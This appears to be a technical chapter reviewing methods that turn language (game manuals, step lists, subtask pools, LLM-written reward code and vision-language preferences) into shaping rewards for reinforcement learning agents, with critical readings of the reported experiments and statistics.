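People have already written instructions for many tasks. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the original manuals of four Atari games, which are two to three pages long and include plenty of irrelevant text, such as trademark notices. Its program classifies touching each object as good or bad, but doesn't extract an ordered list of steps.

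A question-answering model first searches the manual for passages that answer general questions, such as "What is the objective of the game?", and questions about what happens when the player hits each important object. A larger language model, Macaw, then uses these answers to respond to a question such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" A "yes" becomes a reward of 5 and a "no" a penalty of 5. During play, the agent receives this reward or penalty whenever the box around its character overlaps the box around the object.

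Three of the games normally give frequent rewards, so Wu and colleagues withheld the score until the end of each game. They read the positions of objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them on the screen. These are the final scores for A2C, a close relative of A3C, and for Agent57, a much more complex Atari agent:

| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
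| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

The gain in Tennis is large, although none of the agents wins. A reward for every contact with the ball probably teaches the agent to return shots, which is enough to avoid losing badly. The evidence for Ms. Pac-Man is weaker. Over three random seeds, A2C scored 455 ± 63 with the manual and 387 ± 66 without it, so the difference is about as large as the spread. In the same set of runs, the reported Breakout score for A2C with the manual is −4.5, which must be an error because the game only adds points.

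Wu and colleagues also report that Agent57 learned up to 112 times faster with the manual. This figure comes from Breakout, where the agent needed 8,911 steps to match the score plain Agent57 reached after a million. According to the paper's text, this was the normal game, but according to the table's caption, it was the version with delayed rewards. If the caption is right, the speed-up means little, because plain Agent57 scored only 2 in that version.

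The Skiing experiment tested the whole system, including object detection. A2C with the manual did better than A2C alone and scored 60% better than random play, using far fewer frames than the best agents needed. But the detector sometimes merged the skier with a tree, so the agent got no penalty for hitting the tree. It also sometimes missed a flag, so the agent got no reward for reaching it.

A fixed "yes" or "no" per object also can't express a condition. In Ms. Pac-Man, a player who touches a ghost normally loses a life, but after eating a power pellet the player can eat ghosts for extra points. If the model outputs "no" for ghosts, the agent gets a penalty in both cases. The correct reward depends on what happened earlier, which an ordered list keeps track of.

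### Early, missed and unnecessary steps

Suppose a builder gives the Door Key agent this narration: pick up the key, go to the door, open the door, go to the green square. The agent gets a reward of 0.05 for completing each step, once per episode and only in this order.

If the program marks the first step as completed when the agent is only standing next to the key, the agent gets 0.05 and the program moves on to the next step. The agent can then get another 0.05 by walking to the door without the key, but it can't open the door, and it gets no reward for going back. In Kaplan's and Waytowich's systems, the policy also receives the current command as input, so it would receive "go to the door" too soon as well. This is a false positive reward, meaning a language-based reward given when the agent has not done what the text describes.

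Such errors are more common than you might expect from a classifier's accuracy, because the program repeats the test at every step. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 tests is 64%. In practice, errors tend to cluster in similar-looking situations, so some episodes would have none, but an agent can learn to seek out the situations that trigger them.

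In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of early rewards on 16 simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm on a mobile base. They kept the steps and their order but gave 78 of the 80 bonuses earlier, at some checkpoint before the motion was complete. For instance, the robot could get the bonus for grasping a straw before it had a firm grip. The shift averaged about 50 low-level actions, and the success rate fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

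A missed step has the opposite effect. If the program fails to detect that the agent has picked up the key, it keeps checking for that step while the agent opens the door and reaches the goal. The agent then gets the task reward but none of the bonuses. Suppose the program has only one chance to detect each completed step and succeeds with a probability of 80%. An agent that completes all four steps then gets an average of 2.4 bonuses, because each bonus requires the program to detect that step and all the earlier ones (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴). Without the fixed order, the agent would get an average of 3.2.

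If the program misses a completed step, a later test can correct the mistake as long as the condition remains true, such as "the agent is holding the key". But if the program tests whether the agent has just picked up the key, the condition is true only for a moment, and after a miss the agent could earn the bonus only by dropping the key and picking it up again.

A step in the text can also be unnecessary. Suppose the door is unlocked in some layouts, and an agent with a limit of 100 moves can reach the goal in 10 moves directly or in 20 if it fetches the key first. Door Key's task reward is 0.91 for the direct route and 0.82 for the longer one. The direct route earns no bonuses because the agent never completes the text's first step, while the longer route earns four bonuses of 0.05. Ignoring discounting, the totals are 0.91 and 1.02, so the agent learns to fetch a key it doesn't need.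 With bonuses of 0.02, the longer route would total 0.90, slightly less than the direct route.

Dropping the order would also solve this problem. At 0.05 per step, the direct route would then earn three bonuses, for a total of 1.06. But in the layouts with a locked door, the agent would again get a bonus for walking to the door without the key.

### How much order to impose

A fixed order is most useful when the same command appears several times. In Kaplan's list for the first room, "Climb down the ladder" appears three times, and only its place in the list determines which descent should earn the bonus. The order also prevents the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly on one ladder.

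Many tasks, however, don't require a full order. Yin and colleagues instead arrange the steps in groups, and the steps within a group can be done in any order. To pack a lunch, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and then close the box. It gets the bonus for closing the box only if both items are inside. Their program checks each step by reading the simulator's state, so detection errors are rare, but a real robot would need another way to check.

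They started from a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations and added the parts of their reward one at a time. With a reward only for finishing, the policy succeeded on 41.3% of the kitchen episodes. Bonuses for completed steps, in any order, raised this to 47.4%. Larger bonuses for faster completion raised it to 47.9%, and enforcing the order raised it to 49.2%. On a set of tabletop tasks, enforcing the order added only half a point. Repeated evaluations of the full method in the kitchen varied by about one point, so the bonuses fairly clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether enforcing the order did. Enforcing the order may matter more for agents that start from scratch, since a policy trained on demonstrations has mostly seen the steps in a sensible order already.

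Yin and colleagues also varied the number of steps. Finishing the task earns 2.0, and a step completed at the same pace as in the demonstrations earns 0.3, which gives the approximate totals in the middle column:

| Average steps per task | Total bonus at demonstration pace | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.2% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 45.9% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 50.4% |
| 14 | 4.2 | 44.1% |
| 52 | 15.6 | 37.6% |

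Rewarding one well-chosen step gave more than half of the largest gain, but rewarding 52 steps made the agent do worse than rewarding none. Many of the 52 were small movements, such as bringing the gripper slightly closer to an object, and their bonuses added up to far more than the reward for finishing the task. When Yin and colleagues capped the total bonus in the 14-step version, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%. They also saw some agents collect the bonuses and then stand idle until time ran out. A builder should therefore limit the sum of the bonuses as well as the size of each one.

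### Lists written by language models

In Yin's system, a language model writes the steps from a one-line command, and this approach is now common. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) also has a language model split an instruction into ordered subgoals, and a vision-language model then checks whether the robot has completed them. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rewards for short, simple stages are easier to generate than one complex reward for the whole task. The quality of the steps matters. When Yin and colleagues replaced the large model that wrote them with a much smaller one, success fell from 49.1% to 45.7%.

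Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, handle the order differently. Their language model writes the list together with a function that assigns a stage number k to every state. The agent learns from recorded episodes, to which they add a potential-based shaping reward. The potential is

Φ = −(t / T) · (1 / k)

where t is the current step and T is the maximum length of an episode. Suppose T is 100, the agent is at step 50 in stage 1, and discounting is negligible. If the next action takes it to stage 2, the potential rises from −0.5 to −0.255 and the agent gets 0.245. If it stays in stage 1, it gets −0.01. Delay therefore costs a little at every step, and progress recovers part of that cost.

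Because the function depends only on the current state, an error at one step doesn't have to affect the next. An agent that is already past the door can count as being in the last stage even if the program was wrong about when the agent picked up the key. However, Gu and colleagues assume that every successful episode goes through all the stages in order, and the unlocked door breaks that assumption. They report that their method still performs well in small grid worlds and mazes when the order is partly wrong. ELLA avoids a prescribed order by learning from successful episodes which subtasks matter.

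## Rewarding subtasks whose relevance is learned: ELLA

A narration specifies which step the program should check next, but someone has to write it. Most of the BabyAI tasks that Mirchandani and colleagues used would require between 300 and 1,500 narrations, one for each instruction. ELLA (Exploration through Learned Language Abstraction) instead uses a single pool of simple subtasks and learns during training which of them are associated with success on each instruction.

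For the task of putting one object next to another in a single room, the pool contains 36 subtasks, such as "go to the red ball". The subtasks don't have to cover the whole task. "Go to the red ball and then go to the blue ball" consists entirely of "go to" subtasks, but "put the red ball next to the blue box" also requires picking up the ball and putting it down. No subtask in the pool covers either action, so the agent has to discover them by trial and error. Rewarding "go to the red ball" still helps, because the agent is in front of the ball more often.

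### The two classifiers

ELLA's termination classifier takes a state and a subtask and predicts whether the agent has completed the subtask in that state. Mirchandani and colleagues train it before the agent starts learning, with 15,000 positive and negative examples for each type of subtask. Each example shows only a single state, so it is easier to collect than the full recordings that LEARN needs. A person can label the examples, or a program can generate them.

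The relevance classifier predicts whether a subtask helps with an instruction, using only the text of the two and not the state. It trains alongside the agent, on a table that holds a set of subtasks for each instruction. At first, every set contains the whole pool of subtasks, and the classifier marks them all as relevant. The agent therefore gets bonuses for going to any object, which encourages it to explore before its first success.

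Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes.
2. At every step of an episode, the termination classifier checks the state against the whole pool. The first time it detects a subtask in that episode, the program records the subtask. If the relevance classifier marks the subtask as relevant, the agent gets a bonus of λ. If the agent completes several subtasks in the same step, it still gets only one bonus.
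3. If the agent succeeds, the program subtracts the bonuses from its final reward. It also updates the table, keeping only those subtasks that are both in the instruction's current set and in the record of this episode.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
5. Every few rounds, the relevance classifier trains on the table. The subtasks in an instruction's set serve as positive examples and the rest of the pool as negative ones, with the positive examples repeated until the two are balanced.

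In step 2, the program records completed subtasks even if the relevance classifier marks them as irrelevant. A wrong prediction can therefore withhold a bonus, but the program still collects the evidence that would correct the error.

### Two successful runs

Suppose the agent succeeds twice at the instruction "put the red ball next to the blue box", an example from Mirchandani and colleagues. The other objects and the order of events here are invented.

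| | Subtasks completed | Set in the table afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before any success | – | all 36 subtasks |
| First success | go to the grey key, go to the blue box, go to the red ball | the same three |
| Second success | go to the red ball, go to the yellow key | go to the red ball |

In the first run, the agent finds the solution by chance after visiting the grey key and the blue box. In the second, it goes to the red ball, passes the yellow key and puts the ball down. Going to the red ball is the only subtask that appears in both runs. The second run doesn't include "go to the blue box" because the agent can put the ball beside the box without standing directly in front of the box.

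The intersection removes detours, because the agent rarely makes the same detour every time. It also removes the termination classifier's false alarms, unless the same one occurs in every successful run. Subtasks that the classifier misses are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent solves "open the yellow door and pick up the blue box", and the set correctly contains going to the door, opening it and going to the box. If the classifier misses the opening in one successful run, the intersection permanently removes that subtask. If the classifier detects the opening 95% of the time, the subtask has about a 60% chance of remaining in the set after 10 successful runs (0.95¹⁰).

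The set can recover only if an intersection is empty. The program then replaces the old set with the subtasks from the latest run, which may include detours. One wrong set usually matters little, however, because the bonuses depend on the relevance classifier, which learns from all the instructions' sets. If most sets link "put the [object] next to..." with going to that object, a single exception is unlikely to change the prediction.

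### Subtracting the bonuses after a success

Suppose that in the second run the agent reaches the red ball at step 10 and the yellow key at step 30, and finishes the task at step 50. Early in training, the relevance classifier still marks both subtasks as relevant. With bonuses of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the program takes this amount off the final reward:

0.1 × 0.99^(10−50) + 0.1 × 0.99^(30−50) ≈ 0.149 + 0.122 ≈ 0.27

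The program has to subtract more than the 0.2 it gave in bonuses, because a reward at step 50 counts for less than one at step 10 or 30. After discounting, the two bonuses add about 0.164 to the return, and the subtraction removes the same amount. If the time limit is 128 steps, the task reward for finishing at step 50 is about 0.65, and the agent receives 0.38 at that step after the subtraction.

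The agent keeps its bonuses after a failed episode, so a failure in which it found the red ball has a higher return than one in which it found nothing. Successful episodes differ in return only through the task reward, so the agent gains nothing by visiting extra objects on the way. Mirchandani and colleagues note that subtracting the bonuses after failures as well would leave an agent that never succeeds with a return of zero, removing much of the help they provide. Their proof that the optimal policy stays the same requires λ to be small enough that no failed episode can have a higher return than an optimal one.

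### Results on six tasks

Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with LEARN and with PPO without shaping, using three random seeds for each method on each task. The single-room task uses a 7×7 grid, and the other five use two such rooms connected by a door. Each episode also contains randomly placed objects irrelevant to the task. The results are learning curves, so the sizes in the last column are approximate.

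| Task | Example instruction | Subtasks in the pool | Frames plotted | ELLA's gain in sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Next, one room | "put the purple ball next to the blue key" | go to | 100 million | clear |
| Put Next, two rooms | "put the purple ball next to the blue key" | go to | 200 million | larger than in one room |
| Unlock | "open the green door" | pick up | 25 million | clear |
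| Open-and-Pick | "open the red door and pick up the blue box" | open, go to | 30 million | clear |
| Combo | one "put next", "open" or "pick up" instruction | go to | 50 million | none |
| Sequence | two instructions in a set order, such as picking up a key and then moving a box | go to | 80 million | marginal |

In Put Next, a bonus for reaching the right object rewards the agent for covering most of the distance it has to travel, and the distances are longer with two rooms. In Unlock, the door only opens if the agent is holding a key of the same colour, and random exploration rarely gets past this point. ELLA gives a bonus for picking up objects and soon links the green key with the green door. The instruction mentions only the door, so a literal reading would have missed this step. But the result also depended on the researchers' choice of "pick up" subtasks, since going to the key would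 not have been enough.

Shaping of this kind is unnecessary when the subtask is about as hard as the full task, as in Combo. For an instruction like "open the green door", an agent that has reached the door needs just one more action, so a bonus for getting there arrives only slightly before the task reward. ELLA did no better or worse than the other methods on Combo.

Sequence combines two instructions in a fixed order and has more than 1.5 million possible instructions. ELLA refines a set of subtasks only when the agent succeeds at the same instruction again, which rarely happens in Sequence. If an episode lasts about 100 frames and all instructions are equally likely, 80 million frames contain one episode for every two instructions. In the two-room version of Put Next, the agent would see each instruction more than 1,300 times over the frames plotted. The small gain in Sequence probably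 comes from rewarding subtasks in general, as Mirchandani and colleagues suggest, and very little from choosing the right ones.

### Why LEARN did poorly

LEARN, which scores only the mix of actions, did poorly on these tasks. Mirchandani and colleagues point out that LEARN was originally tested on Montezuma's Revenge, which has a fixed layout. In BabyAI, the red ball may be anywhere, so the same instruction can require left turns in one episode and right turns in the next.

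At best, LEARN can learn that a successful Put Next episode contains a pick-up and a drop, but this is true for nearly every Put Next instruction. ELLA's termination classifier uses the state, so it can distinguish a red ball from a grey key.

The comparison shows that action counts are poorly suited to random layouts, but it doesn't separate the effects of ELLA's two changes. A baseline that rewarded all completed subtasks without learning their relevance would have been more informative.

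PPO is also a fairly weak baseline for tasks with sparse rewards, because it has no method for seeking out new situations. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) argues that earlier successes of language-based rewards may owe much to such baselines. In three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, adding a language-based reward helped PPO find solutions it struggled to find alone, though its success rates stayed modest. However, agents with language-based rewards learned more slowly than agents trained with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The paper tested its own reward model, not ELLA, and that model sometimes rewarded behaviour that matched only part of an instruction. Still, beating PPO in BabyAI doesn't show that language was the best source of the extra reward. In an appendix, Mirchandani and colleagues did compare ELLA with RIDE, an exploration bonus that doesn't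 use language.

### Classifier errors and the size of the bonus

Mirchandani and colleagues acknowledge that training an accurate termination classifier can take many examples, which makes ELLA less practical where examples are hard to collect. In BabyAI, the classifier receives each object's type and colour as codes. Learning to recognise objects in camera images would presumably take more data.

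False alarms add up even faster here than with a narration, because the program tests the whole pool of subtasks at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that a poorly trained classifier gives a false alarm on a third of its tests. With 36 subtasks, it would wrongly detect about 12 in the first step. If the errors were independent, fewer than 2% of the subtasks would remain undetected after 10 steps. The agent would get a burst of bonuses at the start of every episode, no matter what it did, and then no more, because each subtask counts only once. The intersection would also stop filtering out irrelevant subtasks, since every successful run would appear to include nearly every subtask. Real errors are not independent, but a poor classifier would probably fail in roughly this way.

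Mirchandani and colleagues measured how well the relevance classifier was learning by comparing its predictions with an oracle, a reference set of the subtasks that are actually relevant. In the two-room version of Put Next, the sets in the table shrank during training and the classifier became very accurate. In Sequence, the sets grew and the classifier was less accurate, which matches the explanation that repeated successes on the same instruction were too rare. A designer can monitor the size of the sets without an oracle. If they stay large while the agent's success rate rises, the program is probably not filtering out the detours.

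The size of the bonus matters too. BabyAI multiplies its rewards by 20, which makes a success worth between 2 and 20. In the one-room version of Put Next, a bonus of 0.015 made little difference, while 0.05 and 0.25 were large enough to help. Bonuses of 3, 5 and 10 distracted the agent from the task and made learning unstable. For the main experiments, Mirchandani and colleagues used 0.25 on Put Next, Unlock and Combo, and 0.5 on Open-and-Pick and Sequence, which have longer time limits.

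### EAGER: bonuses from questions about the instruction

ELLA still requires a person to choose the type of subtask for each task, as with "pick up" for Unlock. Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022), in *EAGER*, avoid this choice by deriving the bonuses from the words of the instruction. Their program hides one noun or adjective at a time, so "put the red ball next to the blue box" becomes four questions:

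- Put the ___ ball next to the blue box.
- Put the red ___ next to the blue box.
- Put the red ball next to the ___ box.
- Put the red ball next to the blue ___.

At every step, a neural network tries to fill the gap in each question from what the agent has seen and done so far in the episode. If the agent has just picked up a red ball, the network may be able to answer the first question. If it does, the agent gets a bonus of λ times the network's confidence in the answer, and the program removes the question from the list. With λ = 0.1 and a confidence of 80%, the bonus is 0.08. Like ELLA, EAGER subtracts the bonuses after a success.

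To keep the network from answering "red" just because the only ball in the room is red, Carta and colleagues trained it to output "no answer" when the question came from a different instruction from the one the agent had carried out. For example, if the agent had put a red box next to a blue ball and the question was "take the red ___ next to the blue key", the correct output was "no answer". They then checked about a hundred episodes in which the network could have guessed an answer from the text and the objects in the room, and found none in which it did so right at the start.

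This check doesn't rule out lucky guesses later in the episode, because a wrong answer carries no penalty and the network tries again at the next step. Once it had started to answer, the network needed an average of 4.4 attempts to get the first adjective of a Put Next instruction right, compared with 1.3 for the last noun. Picking one of BabyAI's six colours at random each time would take six attempts on average. Some of the bonuses for the first adjective may therefore be false positives, given when the network happens to name the right colour. Carta and colleagues found that the weaker performance early in an episode didn't seem to affect the agent's results. Requiring the same correct answer on several consecutive steps could reduce the risk of false positives.

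### What EAGER needs and what it gained

EAGER needs recordings of complete tasks. Carta and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 successful episodes for each of four tasks, all played by BabyAI's scripted bot. In some episodes, they replaced part of the bot's actions with random ones, because an agent is clumsy early in training and a network trained only on direct routes outputs "no answer" too often to help much.

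Carta and colleagues describe EAGER as needing less expert knowledge than ELLA. With EAGER, nobody has to choose the subtasks or label when they are complete, but the recordings show the agent how to do Put Next and Sequence from beginning to end, whereas ELLA's examples show only moments such as standing in front of a ball. Which kind of data is easier to get depends on the environment, and in BabyAI a bot supplies both.

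The recordings were not enough to teach an agent directly. When Carta and colleagues trained an agent to imitate the recordings, it moved around the relevant objects in one-room Put Next but never completed an instruction. A more advanced method for learning from recorded data also had a success rate of zero. Recognising a successful episode apparently takes much less data than producing one, which is a good reason to use a small set of demonstrations to build a shaping reward.

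They compared EAGER with PPO, RIDE and ELLA's public code on four tasks, with four seeds each. They report that EAGER did better than ELLA on Put Next and Unlock, and eventually on Sequence. In Sequence, the lead changed over time:

| Frames | Result in Sequence |
|---|---|
| 0–150 million | ELLA ahead |
| 150–350 million | EAGER overtakes ELLA |
| 350–650 million | about level |
| Over 650 million | EAGER pulls ahead |

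Up to 650 million frames, both agents mostly succeeded only at instructions without a "put next" part, about half of the total. EAGER then improved on the harder half. Carta and colleagues explain that ELLA needs to succeed at these harder instructions before it can learn which subtasks are relevant, while EAGER's network can already recognise progress. The network learned this from recordings of Put Next and Sequence, so part of EAGER's advantage comes from its data. The original ELLA experiment stopped at 80 million frames, too early to show this difference.

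The evidence from Unlock is much weaker. Average rewards at the end of training were 0.890 for EAGER, 0.877 for ELLA and 0.875 for PPO without shaping. If all the agents succeed in every episode, EAGER's solutions are about 11% shorter than ELLA's. Carta and colleagues report p = 1.9 × 10⁻³¹ for the difference between EAGER and ELLA, but four runs per method can hardly support such a small value. If the standard deviations they give (0.011 for EAGER and 0.0006 for ELLA) describe the spread between runs, the same test gives p ≈ 0.09. They probably counted many points from the same runs as independent results.

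It is also unclear how EAGER would help with the key. The instruction "Open the green door" yields questions about "green" and "door". The network's training data included doors that open without a key, but not the Unlock task. ELLA's bonus for picking up the key targets the difficult step more directly.

Carta and colleagues ran two ablations of EAGER that help in judging this type of reward. In the first, they left out the subtraction after successful episodes. On one-room Put Next, the agent learned faster at first but got stuck with a worse policy, so the bonuses did distort the final behaviour without the subtraction. In the second, they used versions of the question-answering network from different points in its training. Agents learned about equally fast with every version that answered more than 56% of the test questions correctly.

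### Language models as the source of subtasks

A large language model that generates the subtasks also selects the relevant ones before the agent has ever succeeded. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, for instance, uses a prompt that describes the environment and specifies verb-noun subtasks such as "Grasp object", a fixed format similar to that of ELLA's pool. ELLA's termination classifier uses a single state, whereas the vision-language model in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* compares the current camera image with the previous one.

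A language model's guesses about relevance can be quite poor. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, had Qwen-2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model, write plans for 20 MiniGrid tasks and compared them with plans written by hand. On average, a plan had eight subtasks and covered 55% of the necessary ones, but 5.3 of its subtasks matched nothing in the hand-written plan. The comparison is crude, because a subtask counts as a match only if it shares at least half of the important words, so a correct paraphrase can fail. The model is also small by current standards, and a larger one would probably do better.

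When Hounwanou and colleagues ran their whole system on Door Key, another problem was that the language model's names for the subtasks didn't match those that the completion test recognised. ELLA avoids this mismatch because its termination classifier learns from examples of every type of subtask in the pool. Its intersection rule could also improve a language model's plan by dropping subtasks that the agent can succeed without, but it could not add the missing ones.

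## Using a pretrained language or vision-language model to make the reward

LEARN needed thousands of descriptions of recorded play, and ELLA needed labeled examples of every type of subtask. A large pretrained model has already learned from general text and images that a key opens a door and what an open drawer looks like. A designer can therefore use it for a new task without collecting such data, but has to decide what to ask it for.

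Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared four options:

- A number. The model rates what the agent currently sees, and the rating is the reward.
- A preference. The model picks which of two observations is closer to the goal, and a smaller network learns a score that agrees with these choices.
- Code. The model writes a program that calculates the reward from named facts about the state, such as the agent's position.
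- A similarity. A program converts the goal text and the observation into lists of numbers and rewards the agent when the two lists are alike.

They tested the options on web forms, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and Meta-World's robot arm. Only preferences worked in all four. Ratings did nearly as well on the short web tasks but much worse in NetHack. Code did well only where it could access the right information about the environment, and similarity did worst overall. The agents had no other reward, so the model's output had to define the task as well as guide learning. A shaping reward only has to guide learning, so an option that failed in this test might still speed up learning when added to a real task reward.

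### Reward code, revised after trial runs

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, used the code option for shaping, mostly in MiniGrid:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads a description of the task and writes a Python function. At every step, the function takes in the agent's view, its action, the task reward and facts such as what the agent is carrying, and returns the total reward. It can also store notes until the end of the episode, for example that it has already given the bonus for the key.
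2. A program runs the function on dummy inputs. If it crashes, the model gets the error message and up to three more attempts.
3. A PPO agent trains with the function for a trial run of 500 episodes. If its success rate reaches 95%, the function is final.
4. Otherwise, the model gets its own code back with the success rate, the average reward and warnings from a few simple alarm rules, and writes a new version. It can do this up to three times.
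5. A new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes with the final function.

In one run on an 8×8 version of Door Key, the first function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps therefore earned as much as opening the door. The trial agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. In the first revision, the model removed the holding bonus and added one for getting farther to the right than before, and success rose to 67%. In the second, it raised the bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 and added more exploration bonuses, and success rose to 78%. In the third, it dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for going 60 steps without moving. With this revision and the longer final training, the agent reached 99%.

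Each entry is the average success rate over the last 100 training episodes, across 10 random seeds. The language model generated a separate function for each seed. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key in another room, and in LavaGap it has to cross a strip of lava through a gap.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot code | Revised code | Hand-made shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
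| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Shaping can hurt on tasks that don't need it. In LavaGap, the agent already succeeded in most episodes without shaping, and the one-shot code made it considerably worse. On a 5×5 version of Door Key, success also fell, from 99.8% without shaping to 85.3% with one-shot code, although revising the code restored it to 99.7%. On two much longer tasks, success stayed at or below 1% with every reward tested. Shaping helped on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which random exploration rarely solves but which break down into a few recognisable steps.

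The 58.3% average for one-shot code on DoorKey-8×8 is misleading, because most functions must have led to either nearly complete success or nearly complete failure. The standard deviation between seeds was 47 points, close to the largest possible for that average. Wang and colleagues also trained agents with every combination of five functions and five random seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (uncertainty range 66% to 100%). If an agent fails on this task, a new function is therefore much more likely to help than another run with the old one.

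They also tried a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn had found more effective than a language-based reward in Montezuma's Revenge. With the best of three bonus weights, the agent solved the 5×5 grid completely but reached only 0.9% success on the 8×8 grid. So a novelty bonus doesn't always work better than a language-based reward, at least within 3,000 episodes.

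### The agent that walked in circles

One reward function the language model generated for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward move, with no limit on the total. Fifty forward moves earned 1.0, more than the task reward for even the fastest solution. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward while reaching the goal in only about 5% of its episodes. The bonus was presumably meant to encourage exploration, but a forward move doesn't indicate progress.

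Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault in the one-shot functions was misreading the environment's interface, such as treating MiniGrid's action 0 as a compass direction when it means "turn left". Better documentation seems to prevent such misreadings. When the prompt listed all seven actions and every available field, an automatic check found no invalid actions or undocumented fields in any of the accepted functions.

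### How much the revisions add

The large gain from revision in the table above may not come from the trial runs alone, because the revision prompt also included a fixed list of common mistakes that the one-shot prompt lacked. The listed mistakes were giving bonuses at every step, confusing the action numbers with directions, and making bonuses too small, with "position-based progress tracking" recommended instead.

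Most of the early changes in the run described above follow this list closely. The model removed a per-step bonus, rewarded progress to the right and raised the bonuses for the key and the door. It may have worked out these changes from the trial results, but the prompt had already suggested them.

Wang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the feedback:

| Feedback during revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
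|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus the fixed list and triggered warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for most of the gain. The triggered warnings may help further, but neither of the last two steps in the table is statistically clear. On DoorKey-8×8, nearly the whole gap comes from one fixed-list run with 1% success. The other nine average about 97%.

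A stricter experiment gave one-shot generation the same full documentation and the same static advice as revision. Each pair of runs also started from the same function and used the same random seed, so only the revisions could make a difference. Wang and colleagues repeated this with two stronger models:

| Model | Task | One-shot code | Revised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
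| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences is significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the test had too little power to show that revision is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision improved four of the 10 runs and made no difference to the other six, which had almost certainly reached nearly 100% already. The test flips the signs of the differences between paired runs. With only four nonzero differences, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, or 0.75 after correction, so even a large improvement in those four runs could not have been significant. The better conclusion is that a strong model with good documentation often gets the function right the first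 time, which leaves revision little to fix.

The trial runs also give agents with revised code more training, up to 4,500 episodes in total instead of 3,000, but this alone doesn't explain the results. With 4,500 episodes and no shaping, agents reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor. With 4,500 episodes and one-shot code, they reached 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8, about the same as with 3,000 episodes. On KeyCorridor they reached 54.8%, up from 31.2% but still well below the 86.7% for revised code.

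Spending the extra episodes on choosing between functions worked much better on DoorKey-8×8 and slightly better on KeyCorridor. When the language model wrote three independent functions and the program kept the one with the best trial run, agents reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. In another version, the language model was given the full documentation, wrote two functions and revised the better one twice without any triggered warnings, and the program kept the best. Agents then reached 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the standard revisions with the same prompt, model and budget. These differences are also within the noise, but they give no reason to prefer detailed diagnosis to trying several functions.

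The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% also looks lucky. Wang and colleagues reran the standard method several times for other tests, using three or five seeds, and its average ranged from 35% to 71% on KeyCorridor and from 93% to 100% on DoorKey-8×8. I'd therefore treat the DoorKey result as solid and the KeyCorridor result as a sign that revision can help, without relying on its size.

Wang and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the language models saw MiniGrid descriptions or code during pretraining. The models probably did, because MiniGrid is public and widely used, and a model may write worse rewards for an environment that nobody has discussed online.

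### Comparing camera images with a goal

Reward code needs facts such as "the agent is carrying a key". A camera on a robot supplies only pixels. Müller and Kudenko instead use preferences between images, in a method they call VLM-PBRS. The designer writes a short goal, such as "Open a drawer", and training then works like this:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without shaping while a program saves images of the scene.
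2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs from the saved images. For each pair, a vision-language model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then answers 0 if the first image is closer to the goal, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference.
3. A small image network learns a score r from these answers.
4. The program converts the score into a potential and recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored experience.
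5. The agent continues training with the new rewards, and the process repeats from step 2.

The image network learns by treating the difference between two scores as a probability. For images A and B, the probability that the model prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the predicted probability that the model prefers A is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the model's answers as likely as possible. The network therefore needs only enough comparisons to rank the images, not an absolute rating of each one.

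The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 · σ(r(s))

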